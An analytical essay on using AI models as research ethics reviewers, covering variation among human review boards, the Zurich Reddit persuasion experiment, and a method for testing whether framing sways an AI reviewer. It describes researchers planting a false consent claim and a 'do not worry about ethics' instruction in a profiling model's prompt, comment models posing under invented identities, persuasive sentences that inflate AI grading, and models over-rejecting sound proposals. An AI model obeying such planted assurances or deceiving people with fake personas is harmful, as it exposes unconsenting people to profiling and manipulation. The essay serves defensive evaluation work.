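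Ethics boards usually ask for changes to a proposal instead of simply approving or rejecting it. The American Association of University Professors cites a study for the National Institutes of Health in which boards rejected few proposals outright but approved fewer than 20% as submitted. If confident prose influences a board, the board may ask for fewer changes. An experiment that counts only approvals and rejections would not detect that effect.

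### When the topic makes members uncomfortable

In *How Institutional Review Boards can be (and are) Weaponized Against Academic Freedom*, Hehman and Salmon, two former board chairs, describe more recent cases in which they believe boards blocked research for reasons unrelated to participants' welfare. In one case, a researcher wanted to use eye-tracking to record where students looked in sexually explicit images. His board rejected the study, saying the images would harm students. He went to a meeting and asked the chair to display them, but the chair refused, saying they disturbed him. When the researcher asked how the members knew the images would cause harm, they said they didn't know but felt they would.

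Hehman and Salmon had already used such images in a study that their own board approved, and they report no adverse events. The case is informative because two boards reached opposite verdicts on similar material. The earlier study also gives them a stake in the dispute, and they tell only the researcher's side. The post argues against interference by boards, so its examples are weak evidence of how common such decisions are.

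In another of Hehman and Salmon's cases, an ethics committee allowed interviews with student lap dancers only if none of them attended the committee's own university. Hehman and Salmon think the university was protecting its image. They may be right, but the committee could have had a more respectable reason, since lecturers might recognise their own students. Outsiders often can't tell whether a board's condition or an investigator's assurance is a real safeguard or an excuse.

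Some researchers have tested a board's concerns with an experiment. The Association for Psychological Science's *'Sensitive'-Topics Research* describes how one team's board assumed that questionnaires about trauma and sex carried more than minimal risk. The team assigned over 500 undergraduates either to an extensive set of such questionnaires, including some about rape and childhood abuse, or to a comparison condition. Yeater and colleagues published the results in 2012 and concluded that the surveys met the standard for minimal risk.

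A model may act as if it were embarrassed when it reads about sex, although as far as anyone knows it feels no embarrassment. Grohmann worried that commercial content policies could make Claude too cautious about the same subjects. Human and AI reviewers may therefore share a bias for unrelated reasons, and a board that consulted a model would take its agreement as confirmation.

### One study at 43 sites

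Boards also differ when they all read the same study. *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (Green, Lowery and colleagues, 2006) reports the decisions boards made about one observational health-services study at 43 sites. The researchers needed approval to run the study and had not set out to compare boards.

| Decision on the same study | Sites (of 43) |
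|---|---|
| Exempt from review | 1 |
| Expedited review, as minimal risk | 10 |
| Full-board review, as more than minimal risk | 31 |
| Rejected as too risky | 1 |

If we pick two of these sites at random, the chance that they made different decisions is about 44%. That is much higher than the noise floor of about 8% that van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured for language models, but the noise floor is how often one model's answers to the same case differ, not how often separate reviewers disagree. Measuring a noise floor for a board would require it to review the same protocol twice, which is hard to arrange because the members would remember it. It is fairer to compare disagreement between boards with disagreement between different models, which can also be wide.

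Green and colleagues report that twelve sites asked for changes that would have increased the risk to participants, and two insisted on them. Differences in how careful the boards were therefore don't fully explain the variation.

Boards often explain such differences by saying they know their own communities. Robert Klitzman, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, interviewed 46 chairs, administrators and members, and argued in *The Myth of Community Differences as the Cause of Variations Among IRBs* (2011) that local values explain less than boards believe. Much of the variation seemed to come from the personalities of chairs and members and from the institution's history, including whether it had been in trouble before. He also found that boards differ in how much they trust investigators. A confident justification might therefore persuade one board and irritate another, so the average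 effect could be close to zero even if individual boards reacted strongly.

Thin guidance leaves more room for framing to influence a board. *IRBs Inconsistently Assess Scientific Merit* (Kusterbeck, 2025) describes an analysis by Michael Wilkes and colleagues of 36 boards' written procedures. Most mentioned basic matters such as study design and recruitment, but only about half covered ways to reduce bias, and 10% mentioned controlling for confounders (other factors that could explain a result). Wilkes concludes that frequently nobody examines the science behind a trial. That goes further than his evidence, because members may know about confounders without written instructions. Still, a reviewer with no checklist has to rely more on general impressions, which are strongly influenced by the investigator's prose.

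### Judging the investigator through the document

The sociologist Laura Stark sat in on board meetings for *Behind Closed Doors* (2012), and her account makes the variation between boards look less random. She found that boards rely on what she calls local precedents, meaning their own earlier decisions about similar studies. A board can therefore be fairly consistent with itself but differ from another board whose past decisions were different.

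This suggests that a claim of precedent would affect boards and models differently. A board would probably give more weight to "You approved my similar study last year" than to "Approved at three universities", which refers to strangers' decisions. Its members can also check the claim about their own decision, at least if they remember the study. Porsdam Mann and colleagues complain that boards often document their reviews poorly and give researchers little explanation for their decisions. A board with bad records has to rely on its longest-serving member or the investigator for an account of what it decided.

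Stark also noticed that members use the protocol to judge the person who wrote it. They usually can't watch the investigator at work, so they look for signs of care in the document. Spelling mistakes and contradictions between forms suggest someone who might be careless with participants too. This is a kind of framing effect, since a typo doesn't change the procedure, but it has some basis because careful people tend to write careful documents.

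A tidy protocol is no longer much evidence of a careful researcher, because anyone can now have a chatbot clean one up in seconds. Board members who haven't adjusted for this will trust some investigators more than they should. Honest investigators who write in a second language and don't use chatbots are the most likely to suffer.

Board members often know the investigator, so they don't need to infer the investigator's character. Sara Huston, a geneticist on a Chicago hospital's board, told Kusterbeck that this familiarity is a potential source of bias, and that members also want to support the institution they work for. She considers members honest on the whole and willing to raise concerns.

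Experiments on other kinds of review give some idea of how much an author's identity matters. Uchida (2025), in *What Do Blind Evaluations Reveal?*, had each of 657 papers submitted to an academic conference reviewed by two people who could see the authors' names and two who couldn't. Hiding the names significantly narrowed the gaps in scores and acceptances between students and other authors, and between institutions. UW–Madison's *Study no race or gender bias seen in initial NIH grant reviews* describes an experiment in which psychologists gave each of 48 real grant proposals invented names that implied a white man, a white woman, a black man or a black woman. Ratings from more than 400 qualified scientists showed no evidence of bias against women or black scientists.

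The results are compatible if reviewers care more about professional standing than about race or gender, although the two experiments also differed in field and in what the reviewers were judging. The narrower gap doesn't prove that the reviewers who saw names were wrong, since a well-known institution may be some evidence of quality. An ethics board can easily remove names from a text before a model reads it, but a human member who has worked with the investigator for ten years will recognise her study without the name.

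### Questions, dissent and delay

A board can also learn things that aren't in the protocol. Thomas Harter, who chairs the board at Emplify Health-Gundersen, told Kusterbeck that it invites the research team whenever a study goes to the full committee. The members summarise the protocol as they understand it and ask what they got wrong. This is a good defence against euphemism, because a member has to say in ordinary words what will happen to the patients while the investigator listens. It also gives a charming investigator a second chance to persuade the board. Harter's board is small enough to do this, but boards with far more protocols would struggle to find the time.

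One of his cases resembles the pain study. A surgical team wanted to test whether a drug given during surgery would reduce shoulder pain afterwards. The board's scientific reviewers pointed out that earlier studies had found no significant difference, and the board asked why it should let the team repeat the work on its patients. The investigator asked for time to explain in the protocol how the new trial differed. The board postponed its vote rather than accept a bare assurance or refuse to listen. A model that reads only the protocol would need to know the earlier studies or search for them to raise the same objection.

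Boards can postpone a decision for other reasons too. Huston describes a study that would have put cameras on babies' cribs to investigate sudden infant death. Members wondered whether courts could use the recordings in child-abuse cases and whether visiting nannies would have to consent. They deferred the study until legal and privacy experts could advise them. A model can also recommend deferral, but only if its review form includes an option for insufficient information.

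Argument among members is another protection. Huston recalls a study that was heading for approval although she thought it was less research than a way for the institution to make money. She spoke up just before the motion to approve, and the board ended up opposing it. The story is encouraging, but it also shows how close the other members came to approving the study. Nemeth and other psychologists who study minority influence have found that a dissenter can make a group think harder and decide better. Such dissent depends on members noticing different things. The panel of simulated reviewers that Thorne and colleagues tested may have added nothing because all five were the same model, with the same blind spots.

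Claimed precedent can sway human boards too. Many hospitals now take part in large trials that a central board has already approved, and the local board only decides whether to run the study with its own patients. Harter says some local boards might assume that such a study must be ethical. His own board has occasionally questioned a study with national approval, but he says this is rare. Nobody has measured how often local boards would have rejected the same protocols without that approval.

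### If many boards used one model

A model has no colleagues to protect and doesn't work for the hospital. The company that sells it may have customers who want quick approvals, but that pressure is less direct than pressure from an investigator who works in the same building. The greater danger is that many boards could adopt the same model and make the same mistake.

Suppose 20 boards each have a 10% chance of approving a particular bad study, and their errors are independent. An investigator who could try all 20 would have an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of getting at least one approval. If all 20 boards instead follow a single model that has a 10% chance of wrongly approving the study because of her wording, there is a 90% chance that every board refuses her and a 10% chance that every board approves. The average number of false approvals is two in both cases.

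Uniformity helps against an investigator who shops around for a lenient board. It does harm when a study has to pass many boards. If the boards are independent, at least one will almost certainly object, and its objection may alert the rest. If they all rely on one model, there is a 10% chance that none will object. That chance would rise if the investigator could rehearse with the same model first, which she can't do with a human board.

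These numbers exaggerate the contrast, because human errors aren't independent. Ceci and colleagues found that boards across the country leaned the same way on the same topics. American research has also been moving towards shared review, independently of AI. Since January 2020, the Common Rule has required most federally funded studies at several American sites to rely on a single board. This removes most of the disagreement that Green and colleagues recorded, but also the chance that a second board will notice what the first one missed.

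Porsdam Mann and colleagues propose giving each institution its own version of Chat-IRB, which should make the models' mistakes less alike. But versions built on one underlying model would probably share some of its weaknesses, including any tendency to be swayed by confident prose. Each version would also learn from its own board's record. A model trained on the decisions of the boards that Ceci and colleagues tested could have learned to rate proposals about reverse discrimination less favorably, and it would have applied that lesson to every new proposal even if the topic made no one uncomfortable.

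## A case in which researchers assured a model that participants had consented

From November 2024 to March 2025, a research team posted comments written by language models on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The people who received these replies didn't know they were in a study. In its prompt for one of the models, the team planned to say, falsely, that these people had consented.

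*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's extended abstract, explains the design. The software assigned each new post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models saw only the post. In the personalised one, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had inferred from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. In the third, the reply came from a model fine-tuned on comments that had previously changed minds in the forum. A further model chose the best of 16 drafts, and a semi-automated account posted it.

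Users of the forum award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind. Personalised comments earned one 18% of the time, generic comments 17% and fine-tuned ones 9%, compared with about 3% for comments by people. Profiling the people who posted therefore made almost no measurable difference. The comparison with comments by people is weak, because the team commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, leaving out posts that were later deleted. The political scientist Kevin Munger argues in *do not worry about ethical implications* that if the most persuasive exchanges were the least likely to be deleted, this could explain the whole effect.

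### What the ethics committee saw and advised

The application went to the ethics committee of the University of Zurich's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences in April 2024. According to the university's statement in Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, the application described a project on whether AI could reduce polarisation in "value-based political discourse". One of the project's four studies would use conversational agents in online forums.

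Despite the study's worthy aim, the committee called it "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules, according to the university's account in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. But the committee's opinions aren't legally binding, and the team broke the forum's rule against undisclosed AI comments, telling no one until it had finished collecting data. Better detection wouldn't have helped here, because the committee had already found the main problems but couldn't enforce its advice.

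The abstract says only that the university's ethics committee approved the study, and the team later gave the forum's moderators an approval number. The claim seems to have been true, since Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval. It was still misleading, because it left out that the committee had also told the team to follow rules that the team then broke. A reviewer who saw "approved at the University of Zurich" in a similar protocol would lack the same kind of information.

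The study may also have changed after the review. The moderators' statement, *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), says that the researchers switched from the "values based arguments" that the committee had authorised to personalised and fine-tuned ones without first consulting the committee. It also quotes the researchers as citing a provision that allows a group application before the details of each study are settled. If the moderators are right, the committee never assessed the profiling that the researchers used.

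It is unclear who was responsible for oversight by then. The university told Swissinfo, in *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, that the lead researcher began the study after leaving in September 2024, and that none of its researchers or students were working on it at the time. Yet the university gave the principal investigator a formal warning.

### What the team told the models

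The researchers put the false assurance in the prompt for the "profiler", the model that inferred personal details from people's posting histories. In one sentence, they told the model that the users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", and that it should not worry about ethics or privacy. 404 Media reproduces the prompt, and Munger quotes the same sentence from the team's pre-analysis plan, a document in which researchers commit to a method in advance.

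404 Media describes this as a prompt used in the experiment. Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, says only that the team planned to use the published prompts. The abstract doesn't include the prompt, but it confirms that a model profiled users. The model therefore very likely received this exact sentence.

The sentence combines a claim with an instruction. The users' consent, if real, would have been a good reason to help with the profiling, so a model should take such a claim into account. The instruction not to worry adds no fact about the users. With it, the researchers only asked the model to stop looking for problems, including those that consent wouldn't solve, such as unsafe storage of the profiles.

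The team told the moderators that it hadn't disclosed the use of AI because disclosure would have made the study "unfeasible". The design thus depended on users not knowing about the AI, yet the team's prompt told the model that they had agreed to take part.

Another prompt, which Willison quotes, told the model writing the comments not to deceive anyone or lie about facts, but allowed it to make up a persona and share details of its past experiences. The resulting accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. "Make up a persona" is a euphemism here for lying about who is speaking, so the prompt forbade deception and requested it in consecutive sentences.

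The main safeguard also looks stronger in the paper's abstract than in the plan. The abstract says that a researcher reviewed every comment to make sure the team published nothing harmful. In the passage of the plan that Munger quotes, the review could happen "before or shortly after" publication, so some people might read a harmful comment before anyone checked it. The reviewer would also delete comments that mentioned being written by AI, so the safeguard partly served to keep the deception going. An ethics reviewer who read only the abstract would give the safeguard too much credit.

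### Disclosure and its consequences

The researchers revealed the study themselves in March 2025, when they wrote to the moderators and described their message as a disclosure step in the approved study. The moderators complained to the university, asking it to investigate how the study had gained approval and to advise against publication. The moderators told the forum's users on 26 April, after more than a month of exchanges, according to a news report archived by the AI Incident Database.

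The university's first response was mild. It told the moderators that it had investigated and issued the warning, but that the committee had no legal authority to prevent publication. It also said that the project had produced important insights and that risks such as trauma were minimal, so suppressing the results would be disproportionate. Retraction Watch quotes Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, as saying that manipulating people through deception and without consent "is not 'low risk'". The bioethicist Samia Hurst told Horizons, in *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), that people who take part in research are providing a service and must be informed even of low risks. By her standard, even minimal risk would not excuse failing to inform the participants.

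Public criticism quickly led the researchers to apologise, decide not to publish and permanently stop using the data. Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) reports that the committee said it would adopt a stricter review process and coordinate with online communities before experiments. Zurich's data protection commissioner told Swissinfo that she was concerned about the apparent profiling, but first had to establish whether to investigate the university or individuals.

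Reddit banned the accounts and announced "formal legal demands" against the university and the team. Its chief legal officer said the company hadn't known about the experiment, but a spokesperson told Research Live that Reddit had identified most of the accounts before the disclosure. Both statements can be true, because Reddit could have recognised the accounts as fake without knowing that researchers ran them.

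Reddit later let the moderators release an archive of the AI comments. *How Far Did They Go?* analyses it for persuasive tactics such as performing an identity and signalling authority. The archive shows what the comment-writing models did, but not whether the profiler would have worked without the assurance.

### What the assurance can and can't tell us

The case shows that at least one team of investigators was willing to write a false statement about consent into a model's instructions. The statement appeared in a plan the team made available to others, and the research went ahead. Designers of AI ethics reviewers should expect some false assurances from investigators.

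The evidence about models is much weaker. The profiler was a research tool, and nobody asked it whether the study was acceptable. The published material also doesn't include a run of the same prompt without the assurance, so the assurance's effect is unknown. Without it, the model might have refused, or it might have inferred a stranger's age and politics from public posts anyway.

Munger believes the researchers lied to get around the model's ethical safeguards. This is a reasonable inference, because it is hard to see why else they would tell the model not to worry. They may have expected the sentence to work, or added it as a precaution without ever seeing a refusal.

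People who mislead a tool would not necessarily mislead an ethics board. Lying to a board is misconduct that could end a career, whereas writing a false line in a prompt may feel more like changing a machine's settings. An AI ethics reviewer falls somewhere between a tool and a board. Investigators might be less truthful when they consult an AI adviser in private than when they submit a signed application, even if a model reads both.

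### What developers say about claims a model can't check

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents describing how their models should behave. Because Anthropic's Claude models usually can't verify who they are talking to, the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choose the response that would be best across the whole group. A stated purpose matters because it changes who is likely to have sent the message. For instance, Claude can give more latitude to someone asking about maximum drug doses if there is good evidence that the person is a doctor, while remembering that people sometimes pretend to be doctors.

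This latitude depends on how much harm is possible. Under the constitution, Claude should refuse some requests even if only one sender in a million would use the answer to hurt people. It can help with others even if most senders have bad intentions, because they could do little damage with the answer. The constitution also treats the consent of the people exposed to a risk as relevant. The Zurich prompt therefore contained a false claim about something that a conscientious model is supposed to consider.

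Businesses and individuals who build services on Claude must accept Anthropic's usage policies, and the constitution says that by doing so they take on responsibility for appropriate use. This fits the ordinary view that someone who lies to get help is to blame for much of what follows. If a model had no good reason to doubt the Zurich team's claim, most of the blame for the profiling would belong to the team.

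The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec focus less on imagining who might have sent a message and more on where an instruction comes from. Users and developers can direct the model within limits, but text in a quotation or attached file has no authority by default, and the model should treat any instructions there as information. Anthropic's constitution has a similar rule for documents that a user shares. The Model Spec also says that a model shouldn't change its position solely to agree with the user. Some help, such as detailed instructions for making a biological weapon, is off limits whatever purpose the user gives.

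These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, which may differ from how the models do behave. Two Claude models were among the judges that deferred to a false expert report in Brown and colleagues' experiment.

### A rule for assistants in a reviewer's job

The rule about attached documents would help a screener. If a protocol contained the sentence "do not worry about ethical implications", the model should not treat it as an instruction, because the board is the user and the protocol is material to examine. The rule is less useful against the other half of the Zurich sentence, "Participants have provided informed consent", because that is a claim and the model still has to assess how credible it is. The rule protects an adviser less, because the adviser's user is the investigator.

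It makes sense for an assistant to give researchers the benefit of the doubt, because doubting everyone obstructs legitimate work. Suppose 1,000 researchers ask a model to analyse posts and say that the people who wrote them have consented, and 950 of the researchers are telling the truth. If the model refuses them all, it blocks 950 legitimate projects to prevent 50 improper ones. When the likely harm is small, believing the researchers may be the best policy.

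Now suppose the same 1,000 researchers submit protocols to an AI ethics reviewer. If the reviewer believes them all, it misses all 50 of the cases it is there to find. Instead of simply believing or refusing them, it can ask for the consent form and an account of how the researchers will use it. The honest researchers lose a little time, and the others have to admit that they don't have a form or forge one. Some might forge one, but that takes more effort and carries more risk than adding a sentence to a prompt.

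Anthropic's exercise can lead to the same answer if the model applies it to the reviewer's situation. Given the range of people who might submit the protocol, the best response to an unsupported claim of consent is usually to ask for evidence. But a model trained mainly as an assistant may respond as an assistant usually would, by accepting a plausible explanation and continuing with the task.

The argument about responsibility doesn't apply here at all. If an investigator lies to a board, she is to blame, but the people in her study have still lost their chance to refuse. Boards review studies in advance because blaming someone afterwards doesn't undo the harm. A user who gives a false reason for wanting advice about her own health also mostly endangers herself, whereas an investigator's false claim about consent endangers people who aren't in the conversation and can't contradict her.

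A reviewer shouldn't assume that investigators are lying about consent, since most such claims are probably true. Rejecting a study because the reviewer couldn't confirm the claim would be over-flagging. But almost all investigators say that their participants consented, so the assertion is weak evidence, and the reviewer should treat the claim as unconfirmed until it has better evidence.

A reviewer with the whole protocol could also have recognized that the Zurich claim was false without any outside evidence. The profiler saw only its instructions and a person's posts, neither of which contradicted the assurance. The rest of the protocol did contradict it, because the experiment depended on users not knowing that they were arguing with AI, and people can't give informed consent to a study they don't know exists.

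## How to test an AI ethics reviewer and make it harder to sway

Most of the evidence so far comes from quizzes, Reddit posts and research papers, so a board that wants to know how a model would treat its protocols has to run its own test. *Diagnostic Foundation for Evaluating LLMs' Research Integrity as Co-Scientists* (2026) describes a basic method the board could use. Models do each research task once normally and four more times under pressure, such as a direct appeal from a named principal investigator. The added messages contain no new facts, so a consistent change in a model's behaviour must come from the pressure.

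### Writing the protocols

The board would start with studies that its ethicists agree should not go ahead as written, then edit each one into a version they agree is acceptable. In the acceptable version of the pain study, all 40 adolescents would receive their usual pain relief, and the researcher would compare their hormone levels with any pain they still report. The board would then write both the risky and the acceptable protocol in four styles: plain, confident, euphemistic and with a claimed precedent. For each study, a ninth text would add a real but incomplete safeguard, such as rescue medication on request, to the plain risky protocol.

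The repairs should be small, so that the twins don't differ in length or quality of writing. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) worked in reverse, taking experiments from published machine-learning papers and planting one flaw in each, typically by changing only 2% of the text. People with graduate training in the field checked 210 of the pairs. They first chose the sounder design without knowing which was the original, then saw the intended flaw and judged whether it was real.

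The checkers accepted 166 pairs. After adjusting for the unusual number of hard cases in the sample, Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86% of the full set is valid. The checkers agreed that the method had changed in most of the pairs they didn't accept, but not that it had become clearly worse. Ethicists will probably disagree at least as often. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), which also planted flaws in research proposals, two validators agreed on only 65.6% of judgements. A board should therefore have at least two ethicists judge every study and put the disputed ones in a separate borderline set. The board can't count false approvals in that set, but it can still check whether one framing regularly gets milder verdicts than another.

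The ethicists also have to confirm that the four versions describe the same study, which software can't do for them. For *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) told Claude Opus 5 to rewrite 504 machine-learning papers in a more confident and a less confident style without changing the science. Their checks included automatic measures of similarity to the original, and the rewrites scored nearly 1 out of 1 on these. But a flawed proposal in *Tampered ML* also shares about 98% of its text with the sound version, and changing "four hours" to "four minutes" would barely affect a similarity score. A better check is to give an ethicist two unlabelled versions in random order and ask for a list of the procedures, risks and safeguards in each. If the lists differ, the board rewrites the protocol.

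*Style over Substance?* also found that six models reviewing the papers consistently favoured the confident versions, so confident writing can improve a document's assessment. Yet Furtmann and Gerard's confident users almost never got a flawed study passed. The results may differ partly because a score can rise without turning a rejection into an acceptance.

The models may have penalised heavy hedging more than they rewarded confidence, which would also explain the result. The less confident papers contained 13.6 hedges (words such as "may" and "appears") per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the originals and 0.8 in the confident versions, so the confident versions were much closer to the originals. A board's test should separate the two effects by comparing each framed version with a plain one.

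The version with a claimed precedent needs the most care. *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) reports an automated check of 191,817 claims, each restated in several styles. In that check, 97.2% of the authoritative restatements still made the original claim, but only 80.8% of those that appealed to consensus did. This may be because "most experts agree that the drug works" is partly a claim about experts. "Approved at three universities" likewise adds a claim about other boards, so the ethicists should check only that the study itself is the same. The board could also include a version with a harmless sentence of similar length, to test whether any added sentence would have changed the verdict.

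### Running the test

Each text goes to the model in a new conversation, with the request and answer form the board would use in practice. The form has to stay the same for every text, because van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that the format alone can change a verdict. The form should include options to approve the study, ask for changes, reject it or ask for more information.

The board submits every text several times and takes the most common verdict. *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026) used 30 independent answers for each wording of an ethical scenario. Five would be enough for a board that tests many protocols, as the calculation below shows.

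A test should have the model judge one protocol at a time, as it would in real reviews. A supplier might instead show that its model can pick the riskier of two protocols, which is easier. When Ebadian and colleagues had models score proposals separately instead of side by side, every model became less accurate, by 4 to 19 percentage points. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored the sound proposal higher in about 69% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

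### What to measure

Four measures together show whether a reviewer is both hard to sway and useful:

- **Rise in false approvals:** the share of risky protocols approved in a framed version, minus the share approved in the plain version.
- **Over-flagging:** the share of repaired twins that the reviewer doesn't approve.
- **Flips above the noise floor:** the share of verdicts that differ between the plain and framed versions, minus the share that differ when the board submits the plain version again.
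- **Response to a real safeguard:** the share of risky protocols that get a milder verdict after the safeguard is added.

Suppose a board tests three models on 100 studies. The table shows invented results for the plain version of each study and the version that claims a precedent. Each verdict is the most common of five.

| Result (out of 100) | Model that rejects everything | Easily swayed model | Steady model |
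|---|---|---|---|
| Risky protocols approved, plain version | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Risky protocols approved, claimed precedent | 0 | 24 | 6 |
| Rise in false approvals | 0 | 19 | 2 |
| Flips between the two versions | 0 | 21 | 4 |
| Flips when the plain version is resubmitted | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Repaired twins not approved | 100 | 12 | 15 |
| Milder verdicts after a real safeguard | 0 | 70 | 68 |

The model that rejects everything would block every good study, and adding a safeguard would not change its verdict, but only the twins show this. It looks perfect on the first five rows because it never approves a bad study and no framing changes its verdict. The easily swayed model has the lowest over-flagging rate of the three, so a supplier could make it look like the best choice by reporting only that figure.

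Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2026) point out in *BASIL* that a model that changes its answer may be giving in to the user or responding sensibly to new evidence. The last row addresses this difficulty. A good ethics reviewer should change its verdict far more often for the nurse who brings pain relief than for the three universities.

The board should also count rejections that become requests for minor changes, since a count of approvals alone would miss them.

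The board should choose its model based on the results. Allen and Peterson warn that choosing a model by its scores on capability benchmarks may favor less stable models. The board would need to repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model, and keep the protocols private so that they don't end up in training data. Ebadian and colleagues have published only part of their set for a similar reason.

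### Why protocols set the sample size

A test with no failures can still be weak evidence. If a reviewer wrongly approves a share p of risky protocols, the chance that it approves none of n independent ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a reviewer wrongly approves none of ten risky protocols, the 95% upper confidence bound on its wrong-approval rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%. A reviewer that wrongly approves a quarter of such studies would still make no mistakes on ten protocols about 6% of the time. With no failures, the bound falls to 9.5% after 30 protocols, below 5% after 59, and to 1% after 299.

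Repeated submissions can't replace more protocols, because the responses to one protocol mostly show how the model treats that protocol. Suppose a board submits ten protocols 200 times each and sees no false approvals. The formula's bound of 0.15% would hold only if the 2,000 results were independent. If the model easily recognises a missing consent form, it will probably do so all 200 times, and the board will still know nothing about how it treats withheld pain relief. Furtmann and Gerard's 2,100 responses to ten flawed excerpts have the same limitation.

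Statisticians use a simple formula to estimate how many independent results such a test is worth:

effective sample size = km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here k is the number of protocols, m is the number of submissions of each, and ρ is the correlation between two responses to the same protocol. With k = 10, m = 200 and ρ = 0.5, the 2,000 responses are worth about 20 independent ones. Submitting each protocol 2,000 times would leave the figure at about 20. Repeats still help measure the noise floor, but after the first few, adding another protocol helps the board much more.

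Different framings of one study aren't independent either. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) makes this point about a test that presented each of 25 facts in five framings, giving 125 prompts. Treating the prompts as 125 independent items would make the results look more certain than they are.

But using the same items in every framing also lets each item serve as its own comparison. In that test, one framing of a falsehood led the model to make 18 errors, while the other four led to between one and four errors on the same facts. The analysis used McNemar's test, which considers only the items on which two framings gave different results. If framing has no effect, those items should change from correct to incorrect about as often as the reverse.

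A board can apply the same test to the plain and framed versions of its risky protocols. If five protocols go from rejected to approved and none goes the other way, chance alone would produce a result that lopsided about 6% of the time. With six protocols, the figure is 3%. A board that uses the conventional 5% threshold therefore needs at least six flips, all in the same direction. If framing changes the decision from rejection to approval for 10% of its risky protocols, a set of ten will usually contain only about one flip, while a set of 100 has about a 94% chance of containing six or more.

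These figures apply only to studies like those in the test. A board that tested the model on 100 surgical protocols would learn little about how it reviews a covert experiment on Reddit. Preparing the test set would take more work than running the model on it. Few boards have 100 suitable protocols and the time to write nine versions of each, so several boards might have to build a set together.

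### A neutral summary

Nobody appears to have tested the usual safeguards on framed ethics protocols, so the evidence for each comes from related tasks.

One proposal is to have one model summarize the protocol neutrally before another model judges it. The first model fills in a form with questions about who will do what to whom, for how long, what participants will feel, what could go wrong and what the researchers would do about it. The second model sees only the form. The first model would leave out assurances like "clearly safe", because they don't answer any of the questions, and would have to restate "brief analgesic deferral" as four hours without pain relief.

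Similar steps have helped in some tests. On hard pairs from *Tampered ML*, models chose the sound design more often when they also received a separate review of each proposal's methods. *DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) had models restate a question in the opposite framing, write guidelines for a fair answer and then revise their first answer. On a test of social stereotypes, this reduced the difference between framings by 92% on average across eight small models. But the right answer to every question in that test was "Unknown", so much of the improvement could have come from the models simply becoming more cautious. In ethics review, that kind of caution would lead to over-flagging.

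A summary can also introduce mistakes. Fukataki and colleagues found that with an ordinary prompt, GPT-4o listed safeguards such as data protection among a study's benefits. If the first model omits a risk, the second model won't receive it. Putting the protocol's own words beside each entry would partly fix this by letting a person check the form quickly. It would expose that person, but not the second model, to the protocol's euphemisms.

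### The board's request

The board should phrase its request as a neutral question, in line with AISI's findings. This costs almost nothing.

The request shouldn't suggest how many problems to find. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026), GPT-4o reported one language error in a passage that contained four. When the prompt led it to expect six, it reported six, but five were trivial or not errors at all. In another passage with four errors, a Claude model reported 11 without a hint and two when the prompt suggested two. A board that asks for "the three main ethical concerns" may get three even if the study has more or fewer.

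The wording of instructions doesn't always change a model's conclusions much. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 reanalysed published studies under three sets of instructions. Its conclusions matched the originals in 80% of studies with neutral instructions, 82% when it was told to expect the claim to be robust and 77% when it was told to be sceptical. These differences are too small to show a clear effect. Instructions may sway a model less when it has data to analyse than when it has to judge whether a risk is reasonable.

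A board could instead tell the model to be harsh, but this can make it reject many sound proposals. *SoundnessBench* (2026) reports that models with an aggressive reviewing prompt wrongly rejected an average of 63.8% of sound research proposals. The models might have been catching real flaws that human reviewers had missed, but the rate was still 61.3% for proposals from papers that conferences had singled out as especially good. A board that used such a prompt would have fewer false approvals, but its staff would spend their time overruling the model and might eventually stop reading its objections.

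### Names and prestige

Removing names and institutions stops a model from giving a study credit for its author's reputation. In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) changed only the author information and found that models' reviews consistently favoured people from highly ranked institutions. Seniority and publication record could also affect the decision on borderline papers. These preferences were stronger in the probabilities the models assigned to each possible rating than in the ratings they gave, so a test based only on final ratings may underestimate them.

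Identities are difficult to hide completely. *Prestige over merit* (2025) notes that human reviewers often recognise senior authors in anonymous papers. *Using Large Language Models to Support High Volume Application Review* (2026) reports that automatic tools struggle to remove identifying details, such as a named mentor or an unusual research project, from student applications. Protocols contain many such details.

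Anonymity can also hide an ethical problem. In Grohmann's invented proposal, the surgeon who wants to interview patients is the lead consultant on their ward. A tool that deleted everything about the surgeon would hide this conflict of interest. The board should remove the name, the university and the awards, but keep the investigator's relevant training, sources of funding and relationship to the participants. Someone has to decide which details to keep, so this safeguard takes more staff time than it seems to.

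### Checking claimed precedents

Claims about a reviewer's own past decisions may be especially persuasive. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) had 14 models grade incorrect solutions to maths problems, with and without an added persuasive sentence. Some sentences appealed to consistency, for example by saying that the grader had always supported this kind of reasoning. In the detailed results for four of the models, these appeals raised the average score in 22 of 24 comparisons, by an average of 3.55% in those 22. When citing an expert raised scores, the average increase was 2.49%, and when claiming majority support did, it was 1.41%.

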